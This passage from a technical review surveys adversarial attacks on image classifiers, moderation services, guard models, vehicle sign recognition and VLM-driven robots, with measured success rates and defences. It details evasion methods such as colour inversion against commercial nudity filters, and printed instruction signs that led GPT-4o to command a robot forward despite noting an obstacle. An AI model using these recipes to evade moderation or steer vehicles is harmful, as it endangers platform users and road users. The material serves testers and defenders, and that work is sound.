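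Another type of detector requires no training. It passes a picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses the picture and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder reconstructs its own generator's pictures more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that the picture is AI-made. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer attacked three such detectors by computing perturbations that increase this error.

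Detector performance is given as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-made picture a more suspicious score than a random real one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors generally did no better than guessing. Attackers may not need to know which autoencoder the detector uses, since perturbations computed on one also worked against others. Light JPEG compression restored a little of the detectors' performance, but stronger compression removed that benefit. One detector's optional second score became more reliable as the perturbation grew. This could help defenders, although the score helped much less against the stronger of the two attacks.

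Both of these attacks use knowledge of how the detector works. The evidence is mixed on how well attacks work without access to the weights. In 2020, Carlini and Farid used a surrogate model to lower one classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22, according to Demchenko and colleagues. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) tested transferred perturbations after JPEG compression, blur and noise, and its method reduced a detector's accuracy more than rival attacks did in most of these conditions. But *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for these detectors, cites a finding that perturbations do not transfer easily between older convolutional networks and CLIP-based detectors. An attacker who doesn't know which kind a platform uses may have to compute perturbations on both kinds.

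### Safe pictures made to look unsafe

An attacker may also want a moderation system to reject harmless pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this with guard models, which check a user's picture and text before another model answers. An attacker could post altered photographs that look ordinary online, and the service would refuse requests from people who later used them.

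Shi and colleagues computed perturbations that moved harmless photographs towards the average features of many unsafe ones. They used the guard's own weights, which are public for several of these models. Because an attacker cannot know what users will ask, they tested each picture with ten realistic requests not used in the calculation. The four guards wrongly rejected 70% to 81% of these requests at 8/255, and 76% to 86% at 16/255. The attack could also make one guard produce a particular accusation, such as violent crime, in about 80% of cases.

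Ordinary image processing reduced the effect but did not remove it. At 8/255, the rate for one guard fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression and to 61.4% after smoothing. Fewer than 4% of the images caused a false alarm when Shi and colleagues tried them on guards other than the one they had attacked.

That low figure does not show that closed guards are safe. Shi and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single guard and regarded poor transfer as an advantage, because a company attacking a competitor would not want to disrupt its own guard. They did not combine several encoders, although doing so made a large difference in attacks on vision-language models. For now, the measured risk applies to services that use a guard with public weights. The developers of those services can test for false alarms with the same white-box method.

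### What is still uncertain

It is unclear how many people would notice the altered pictures. Budhkar and colleagues did not test the pictures on viewers, and Shi and colleagues relied on sample pictures and a software measure of similarity. This uncertainty matters most at 16/255, where the success rates are highest. If viewers often distrust such pictures, the lower rates at 8/255 are a better guide to the risk.

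It is also uncertain how long an altered picture keeps working. Companies regularly replace their models, and models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are already available. An attacker can recompute a picture for a few cents, but a picture already in circulation might stop working after an update. These experiments also do not show that anyone is using the attacks outside research. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described such use as a future possibility.

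These attacks are still cheap to test. At the prices assumed above, a developer could alter 100 pictures with Nie's method for $3.40 and send each one to the product five times for another $5. Testing at both 8/255 and 16/255 would cost about $17, and the developer would have a measurement of their own system instead of relying on published rates, which vary widely. Skipping the test is easiest to justify when nobody relies on the product's reading of a picture that someone else supplied.

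## Emoji, logos, written words and colour changes that mislead classifiers

Anyone with a basic photo editor can invert a photograph's colours or write a word across it. If such edits make deployed systems fail, testers should try them before computing perturbations, because far more people can make the edits. The best evidence that these edits cause failures comes from content moderation services. The evidence is weaker for written words and logos on current commercial models, and there is hardly any for emoji.

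Simple edits can mislead a classifier in several ways. Inverting, blurring or converting the whole picture to greyscale alters the colours or fine detail that the model relies on. A written word can lead the model to label the picture with that word. A logo or sticker can be a cue for another category if the two often appeared together in the training data. An added object can cover the part of the picture that matters, or the model can label the added object instead of the original subject.

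### Colour changes on moderation services

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation, three commercial services that screen uploaded pictures. They sent about 600,000 queries and used seven edits. Three are fixed: greyscale, colour inversion, and swapping the red, green and blue values. The other four can be made stronger or weaker: two kinds of blur, Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

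They first sent each picture unedited and kept only those that the service flagged as unsafe. An attack succeeded if the service then accepted the edited version. Of 1,000 pornographic pictures, Amazon flagged 962, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. The fixed edits had these success rates:

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
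| Swapped colour values | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |

Inversion replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v, so a black pixel becomes white, which is a far larger change than a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows. Amazon's service accepted 423 of the 962 pictures after inversion. Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as flagged if Amazon returned even one moderation label, so a lenient threshold can't explain this result.

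The apparently small effect of greyscale in this table doesn't extend to other material. Alecci and colleagues tested OpenAI's free service on two more collections. UnsafeBench supplied sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, and Hateful Memes supplied memes whose meaning can depend on both the picture and its text.

| Edit | Pornography | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
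| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Swapped colour values | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Part of the difference may come from borderline pictures. OpenAI's service flagged 91.2% of the unedited pornographic pictures, but only 23.4% of the UnsafeBench pictures and 11.5% of the memes, though both of those collections also contain harmless pictures. If many of the flagged pictures were close to the service's threshold, almost any edit could have changed the decision. Greyscale and swapped colours succeeded at nearly the same rate on both collections, which fits this explanation. Colour could also matter more in some of these pictures, for instance where it shows that a stain is blood. A tester can distinguish these explanations by recording the confidence score before and after the edit, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is much less worrying than a fall from 0.99 to 0.01.

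Averaged over all seven edits, self-harm images in UnsafeBench got past the classifiers most often and violent images generally least often.

An older test found much higher failure rates on a simpler task. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, sent 100 cat photographs to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai after adding noise, rotating them or keeping only one colour. With noise added, Amazon's service still gave "cat" as the top label for more than half the pictures, but the other services did so for almost none. Microsoft's service had recognised only 58 of the 100 unedited cats, so ordinary errors may account for up to 42 percentage points of its published failure rate, which counts every wrong label. The tasks and the strength of the edits were different in 2026, so the lower rates that year do not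 show that services have improved.

Goodman and Wei also cite a study of altered pictures used in real online promotions of illicit services. So at least some attackers have used edits of this general kind, like the phishers who used blurred logos.

### What a similarity limit permits

Enough blur or noise defeats any classifier, because it leaves nothing to recognise. Alecci and colleagues therefore required pictures altered with the four adjustable edits to stay similar to the originals. They measured similarity with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), a score that is 1 for identical pictures and falls as they become less alike.

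The score compares two pictures in small windows and at several resolutions. It takes account of brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark in each window. The pattern term is close to the correlation between the two sets of pixel values,

s ≈ σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ),

where σₓᵧ is their covariance and σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations. If the same places are light and dark in both windows, s is near 1. If noise has drowned the pattern, s is near 0.

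For each picture, Alecci and colleagues chose the strongest tested setting that kept the score at or above a given limit. At a limit of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise got 45.53% of the flagged pornographic pictures past Amazon's service, 31.68% past Google's and 30.37% past OpenAI's. Success rates rose as the limit fell, because lower limits permit stronger edits. Hateful memes were already vulnerable under strict limits, while the rates for pornographic pictures started low and rose steeply.

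They also looked for the weakest setting that changed OpenAI's decision on each pornographic picture, this time with no limit. Gaussian noise changed the decision on every picture, salt-and-pepper noise on 99.56%, and the two kinds of blur on 89.14% and 85.96%. For both kinds of noise, the decision on the median picture changed at about 40% of the strongest setting. These figures are weak evidence of a security problem, because some of the pictures may no longer have been recognisable.

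A limit of 0.6 is also only a rough guide to what people can recognise. A small sticker over the only weapon in a picture leaves most windows unchanged, so the score stays high even though the picture may no longer break any rule. Inversion turns light areas dark and dark areas light, which makes s about −1, yet people can usually tell what a photographic negative shows. Alecci and colleagues did not apply the limit to the three fixed edits and report no ratings by people, so the 43.97% for inversion depends on their own judgement that the pictures remained recognisable.

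### Written words

The best-known attack with a written word dates from 2021 and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms, including one that responded to both pictures of piggy banks and the text "$$$". OpenAI reported that activating this unit with dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting often worked too, so an attacker needed only pen and paper. The researchers also put a note with the word "iPod" on an apple.

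Fort tried the reverse in a March 2021 blog post, *Pixels still beat text*, by pasting the correct category name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, but a small computed perturbation could still change its answer to a third category, regardless of the label. Fort argued that a written label should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. That is reasonable if the task is vague, because "iPod" is a fair caption for a picture of an apple with that word on it. It is less convincing if the model has to name the object, since a person would still answer "apple".

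In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of kinds of object next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, 1,162 pictures in all. For comparison, they copied each picture and painted over the word on the copy in the note's colour. The models had to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with written word |
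|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large version from OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

A word written in the image lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models, and by much less in the large commercial models. Those commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how often current ones fail. The test may also have been harder than an open question, because it offered the written word as one of only two answers.

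A larger language model seems to help, but size is not the only factor. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was 71.0% accurate with the written word, well below the smaller LLaVA 34B. One CLIP design scored from 68% to 92% on the same pictures, depending on its training data. Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better in their test, but this reduced its overall performance and did not clearly make it more robust. A developer therefore has to test the finished model rather than rely on a score for its encoder.

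*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested whether a misleading word's appearance or its meaning causes errors. The study used 600 pictures with misleading text and changed only the text. Two open vision-language models had the following average accuracy.

| Version of the picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added text | 88.92% |
| Misleading text | 57.08% |
| Same text, blurred, rotated or otherwise changed in look | 64.64% |
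| Text deleted or given another meaning | 86.57% |

The meaning of the words was clearly the main cause. Testers can use this result to design a control. If a misleading word changes the answer but an unrelated word of the same size does not, the model is using the word as evidence about the object. Lu and colleagues also built a defence on this result, which replaces suspicious text with two different irrelevant words and accepts a new answer only if both versions produce it. Across several test sets and four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, it corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading text and made only 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. However, each question takes several calls to the model.

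The same weakness can affect machines that act on what they see, such as the household robots in *Not What You Asked For* (2026).

### Logos, stickers and emoji

A logo can mislead a model even if it has no obvious connection with the wrong answer. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, collected about 87,000 logos and similar graphics from a set of web pictures. They pasted each one into the corner of test pictures and counted how often a model then gave a chosen answer. They kept the 50 most effective graphics and removed any that showed the chosen answer, such as a drawing of a traffic light when that answer was "traffic light".

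The team used this search against three detectors of hateful memes, all based on CLIP. With up to four logos added, two of the detectors recognised almost none of the hateful memes, and their accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. Logos chosen at random had little effect, so a spammer who happens to add a company's logo will probably gain nothing. Pasting a logo is easy, but finding one that works took thousands of trials on a model, so these attacks only partly count as simple edits.

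Two defences restored some of the lost accuracy. One averages the model's answers over ten crops of the picture, so that the logo is missing from some of them. The other detects logos and covers them. Cropping generally worked better for recognising objects, but covering worked better for memes, because cropping can remove text that the model needs.

A follow-up, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025), added graphics without text and words that do not exactly match the wrong answer. For instance, the misspelling "senors" made models more likely to classify a person as a senior, and red-and-white designs steered them towards Japan. The tasks included recognising age, facial expression, aircraft models and countries. Attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time on CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training method) and LLaVA, and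 words worked better than pictures. Combinations came close to 100% in some cases. Marks found on one model also worked on others up to 90% of the time, so an attacker could search for them on a surrogate model. Describing the added marks in the prompt lowered success rates by at most 15%. The team did not test a commercial service.

Few studies have directly tested emoji or cartoon stickers on images. Most published emoji attacks insert them as characters into text for language models. The closest physical test is *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), in which real stickers on people's faces fooled face recognition in up to 98.46% of video frames. But the researchers used an optimisation method to decide how to apply the stickers, so the result does not show what a casually placed one would do.

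The studies of logos suggest that most emoji would have little effect and a few might have a large one. A developer can check this by pasting a varied set of emoji onto pictures that the model handles correctly. If one emoji changes none of 400 answers, its true success rate on similar pictures is below about 3/400, or 0.75%, at 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to other emoji, which might have different associations.

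### Objects that hide or distract

An added object can cause an error simply by covering something important. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues also tested each picture with a blank mask in the same position. They kept only the pictures that the model still classified correctly with the mask, and counted a success if the mark then produced the chosen wrong answer:

ASR = #{mark gives the wrong answer and mask gives the right one} / #{mask gives the right one}.

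Suppose a sticker produces the chosen wrong answer on 60 of 100 pictures, and a blank mask causes errors on 20, 15 of which are among the 60. Excluding those 20 pictures leaves the sticker with 45 successes out of 80, or 56%. A tester who skipped the blank-mask check might blame the sticker's design for errors that any opaque square would cause.

Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, studied objects that people might see but ignore, such as an insect on a stop sign. They trained an image generator to produce moth-like patterns that made a classifier read the sign as a speed limit of 80. Moths 128 pixels wide worked, but they filled a quarter of the 256-by-256-pixel picture. At 32 pixels, or about 1.6% of the picture, the method found no successful pattern in 20,000 rounds. On a general image classifier, even with optimised placement, the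 small moths succeeded in only five of 50 tasks, compared with 49 for the large ones. The patterns were computed, so a photograph of an ordinary moth would probably be less effective.

Goodman and Wei also blended their cat photographs with detailed background pictures. This fooled all four services almost every time when the cat made up only 10% to 20% of the mixture. They considered a cat at 20% still recognisable but did not report testing this with viewers. If many people had missed the cat, another answer would have been correct.

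### Whether the picture still means the same to a person

The success rate of a visible edit depends on which edited pictures count as valid. An edited picture is valid if the correct answer for the product's task is unchanged. A greyscale photograph of a naked person still breaks a rule against nudity. But a greyscale photograph of a traffic light may no longer show which light is on, so a wrong answer about the signal would not count as a model error.

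People judging an edited picture should not see the original first, because it would tell them what to look for. They should answer the same question as the model, using the same categories or rules, and be allowed to say they can't tell. The test should include some unedited pictures to show how often people disagree even without an edit.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of people and models on 300 pictures, each with one text in thin outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. Ten people took part, and two of them saw each picture. They typed whatever they could read, with instructions not to guess, and read both texts completely in 96.0% of cases. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the shaded text in at most 1% of cases, even with a prompt that explained where to look.

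When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared for both people and models. The models then read the shaded text in 93.7% to 100% of cases, so the sharper text had been interfering. The first result is meaningful because the team also tested people. Without that check, the shaded text might simply have been illegible. The experiment tested reading and does not show that a moderation service would make the same mistake.

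Moderation tests need a smaller version of this check, since few people should have to look at hundreds of disturbing pictures. Raters need to see only a sample of the edited pictures that got through. Suppose they looked at 100 of the 423 inverted pictures that Amazon's service accepted, and agreed that 90 were still pornographic. About 381 of the 423 would then be real failures, and the success rate would be at least 381/962, or 39.6%. If they agreed on only 20, the rate might be as low as 8.8%.

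*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) showed that one file can display differently to a person and to a model, so raters should look at the picture as users will see it.

### Whether to test simple edits first

Computed perturbations have evaded moderation more often than fixed edits where researchers have measured both, although the tests used different pictures and services. Zhang and colleagues got all 100 of their altered explicit pictures past two commercial detectors, while most of the fixed edits that Alecci and colleagues tried on pornography failed more than 90% of the time. But an attacker can try several edits on the same picture. On UnsafeBench, at least one of the three fixed edits must have worked on between 34.66% and 67.9% of the flagged pictures, depending on how much the successes overlap.

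Simple edits and computed perturbations cost nearly the same to test. At one cent per query, sending 1,000 pictures unedited and with each of three fixed edits costs $40, and computing a perturbation adds only a few cents per picture. A better reason to test simple edits first is that almost any user can make them. The same changes also occur innocently. For example, a service that misses greyscale pictures may also miss old black-and-white photographs.

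Testers should choose edits to suit the product. For a classifier built on CLIP, misleading words are an obvious starting point because they reduce such models' accuracy so much. For a moderation service, inversion and noise deserve priority, even if the underlying model handles written words well. OpenAI built its moderation service on GPT-4o, the model whose accuracy fell least when sticky notes were added, but inversion still got more than a third of the flagged UnsafeBench pictures past it. Alecci and colleagues recommend that platforms combine such services with other checks and send uncertain cases to people.

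## Whether attacks work on cameras, vehicles and street signs

The attacks described so far use image files in which the attacker can set every pixel. A car or robot takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to change something in front of the camera, for instance with a sticker, a printed sign or a projected pattern. The product may then combine many pictures, and readings from other sensors, before it acts. An attack matters only if it achieves system-level success, meaning that it changes what the whole product does and not only its model's output. In the largest test on production cars, printed stickers rarely achieved this. Printed words and repeating patterns have done better, but mostly in simulators and on research vehicles.

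### What a printed attack has to survive

A printed patch has to keep working despite camera noise, imperfect printing, and changes in viewing angle, distance and light, as Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, point out. Distance alone removes much of the patch's detail. An object of width W at distance Z is about

F · W / Z

pixels wide in the picture, where F is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With F = 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. A sticker over a fifth of the sign then has about 45 pixels in total, so small shapes that were separate on paper have merged. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign also looks half as wide.

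Attackers prepare for this with a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch for its average effect over many simulated conditions:

minimise over p  E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ J(θ, A(x, p, t), y*) ].

Here p is the patch, y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and A(x, p, t) is photograph x with the patch drawn in under conditions t. Budhkar and colleagues averaged in the same way over compression and screenshot effects to attack detectors of AI-made images. A printed patch needs an average over random angles, distances and brightness levels instead. Suppose one patch always fools the model from straight ahead but never from three other angles, while another fools it half the time from each of the four angles. Their average success rates are 25% and 50%, so the second patch is better by this measure. Attackers often add penalties for colours that are hard to print and for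 abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### Early results on traffic signs

Researchers published at least six physical attacks on traffic-sign detectors between 2017 and 2024. In a hiding attack, a sticker or poster stops the detector from finding a real sign. In an appearing attack, a poster makes it report a sign that isn't there. Three of the hiding attacks became standard points of comparison: RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). The three teams reported success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, respectively, on the models they had used to design the attacks. On other research models, the rates were 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

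The early work drew wide press coverage, with headlines about stickers that could confuse self-driving cars. But nearly all the tests used research models. Only two of the six papers tested a commercial car, and each covered just one car model. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake.

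### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the three hiding attacks on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, which gave five car-sign pairs. For each sign, the researchers printed six patches, one for each combination of attack and surrogate model (three attacks and two surrogates), so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and patch.

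The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past each one three times at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Kept the sign in memory | Patches that hid the sign |
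|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two hid the sign in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the inventors had released their code. On the research models, the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the difference.

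The published success rates also did not predict which attacks would work. RP₂ had the lowest rate on other models, but one of its patches hid the stop sign from C2 every time. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars.

The average of 6.67% is a reasonable guide for someone who puts a sticker on a sign without targeting a particular car. It would mislead the manufacturer of C2, whose stop-sign display failed for a third of the patches. An attacker targeting that car could print all six patches and keep the ones that worked.

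The individual results are less certain than the total, because an attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

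### How cars keep signs in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored each sign after detecting it. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds. These cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

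With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Let hᵢ be the chance that a patch hides a real sign at moment i, and aᵢ the chance that a poster produces a false one. If the m moments are independent, the chances of overall success are

P(hide) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ  and  P(fake) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

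Over ten independent moments, a patch that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding it every time. A poster that produces a false sign with only 10% probability at each moment has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of producing one at least once. Comparing the two attacks by their average success per frame would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Real moments are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same model the same print in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. A patch that works in one frame will therefore probably work in the next. Suppose the 90% comes entirely from the weather, so that the patch works at every moment on nine days out of ten and never works on the tenth. It then hides the sign on 90% of drives, not 35%. A poster that depended on the weather in the same way would succeed on 10% of drives,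 not 65%. Actual rates probably lie between these extremes. In the car tests, every combination either succeeded on all three runs or failed on all three. Strong dependence would produce this pattern, but so would success rates near 0% or 100% at each moment.

A car's speed also affects whether a sign stays hidden. Wang and colleagues estimate the number of moments as d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store the sign. For d = 50 metres and t = 1 second, a car has about 22 moments at 5 miles per hour and between four and five at 25 miles per hour. If an attack has a 90% chance of success at each moment, independently of the others, the sign stays hidden throughout 9% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 62% of the time at 25. The researchers drove slowly for safety, which may have made the hiding attacks look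 weaker than they would be on a road.

To see how much memory could matter, the researchers measured the attacks' success frame by frame on research models, at distances of up to 30 metres. They then used the formula to estimate success over a whole approach at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
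| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over a single stretch of road, because a system with memory can retain a sign once it has detected it. With white-box access, RP₂ hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Expectation over transformation does not prevent this, since a patch can do well on average and still almost always fail at one distance. Memory helps appearing attacks, so improving their success per frame may add little. A design that raised RP₂'s success per frame from below 70% to above 80% raised its estimated overall success only from 98.2% to 100%.

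Memory cannot fully explain why the patches failed on the cars. C1 resisted all six patches even though it did not keep the stop sign in memory. The only car that any patch fooled was C2, which did keep the sign in memory. The cars' detectors may respond to different patterns from the surrogate models, but nobody outside the companies can check this without access to the detectors.

### Printed instructions for robots

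Some experimental robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. Such a model can read text, so an attacker can put a written instruction in front of the camera, much as attackers use written labels to mislead image classifiers. Large letters are also easier to recognise from different distances and angles than a fine computed pattern.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs of this kind on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights. They had a language model propose short phrases, tried them on the target, and used the results to improve the next proposals. An optimiser then chose among the phrases and adjusted the sign's colours. The attack does not need the model's weights, but they assume that the attacker can query the model and knows the instructions the robot's developer gave it.

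They applied the finished signs to images not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task and images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing, simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone, simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
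| Driving, street photographs with the sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on an obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The results without a sign matter most for InternVL, which already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time in the driving task. Adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading.

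Only the last two rows involve printed signs and a real camera. The researchers put a second robot in front of the car, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o identified the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then commanded the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The team measured success on photographs from the car's camera, so the percentages describe the model's commands, not collisions.

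They also tested the landing task in a closed-loop simulator, in which the model's decisions control the drone and determine what it sees next. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present. An ordinary computed patch did much worse in the landing task on another model, LLaVA 1.6, succeeding 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%.

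The robot experiment had no control run with a neutrally worded sign. In the runs without an attack, Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that had carried the signs, so some of the effect could come from the presence of any sign. Most of it probably comes from the words, since they appear in GPT-4o's reasoning, and the attack's success rate in the landing task was 6.3% with badly chosen phrases, compared with 72.75% for the full attack.

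Disabling text recognition would stop these attacks but would also keep a vehicle from obeying a road worker's handheld sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. They did not test a commercial vehicle, and Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing self-driving cars yet.

### Patterns that distort distance

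Attacks on depth estimation try to change how far away an object seems to be. Many robots and some vehicles measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If B is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = F · B / s.

If the focal length F is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two pictures. The software finds this shift by matching each part of the left-hand picture to the most similar part of the right-hand one. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about as well as the correct 30, and they correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

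A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system judge part of it to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, according to the university's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a test facility, and found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the error without an attacker. The team also developed defences that recognise repeating patterns or change how the models respond to them. The announcement gives no success rates, so it does not show how often a pattern would make a car brake.

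In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated texture had almost no effect on the model, which estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Leaving gaps between the repeated textures made the patch effective, and it also misled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera. A tester who tried only one repeating pattern could therefore miss the problem.

Other attacks cover more of the object or interfere with the camera itself. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes it blend into the background of the depth map. Its system-level tests used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. The texture transferred less well to depth models that refine their estimate in several rounds. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratches engraved on real camera covers made a vehicle seem up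 to 10.7% closer in a daytime test. The attacker would need access to the victim's camera, which is harder to get than access to a street sign.

Changes in viewing angle usually weaken a patch, but an attacker can also exploit them. The static car camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) looks different as another vehicle approaches. In one case study, the estimated position of the camouflaged car drifted by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres, as if it were moving into the approaching vehicle's path, and the approaching vehicle braked hard. Software that checks whether successive positions form a plausible movement might accept such a drift. The result comes from a limited set of perception models and driving systems, and the effect may vary with other sensors and planning software, according to the paper.

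### Measuring where a patch works

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a researcher arranged for a car covered in a computed pattern to be driven past a licence-plate camera. The researcher called the result effective, but TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) gives no measured success rate. A successful demonstration shows that an attack can work under at least one set of conditions, but a manufacturer also needs to know the full range of conditions under which it works.

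Yuan and Zhang call this range the patch's operational envelope. If θ stands for the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and camera settings, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

E = { θ : S(θ) = 1 }.

AdvScene estimates the envelope in four steps. First, the tester photographs a real place from many positions, and software uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to build a three-dimensional copy of it from many small coloured blobs. Second, an existing attack produces a patch for one chosen view. Third, AdvScene attaches the patch to the object's surface in the copy. Fourth, it renders the scene from other positions and runs the model on the resulting pictures. The patch stays the same throughout, as a real sticker would.

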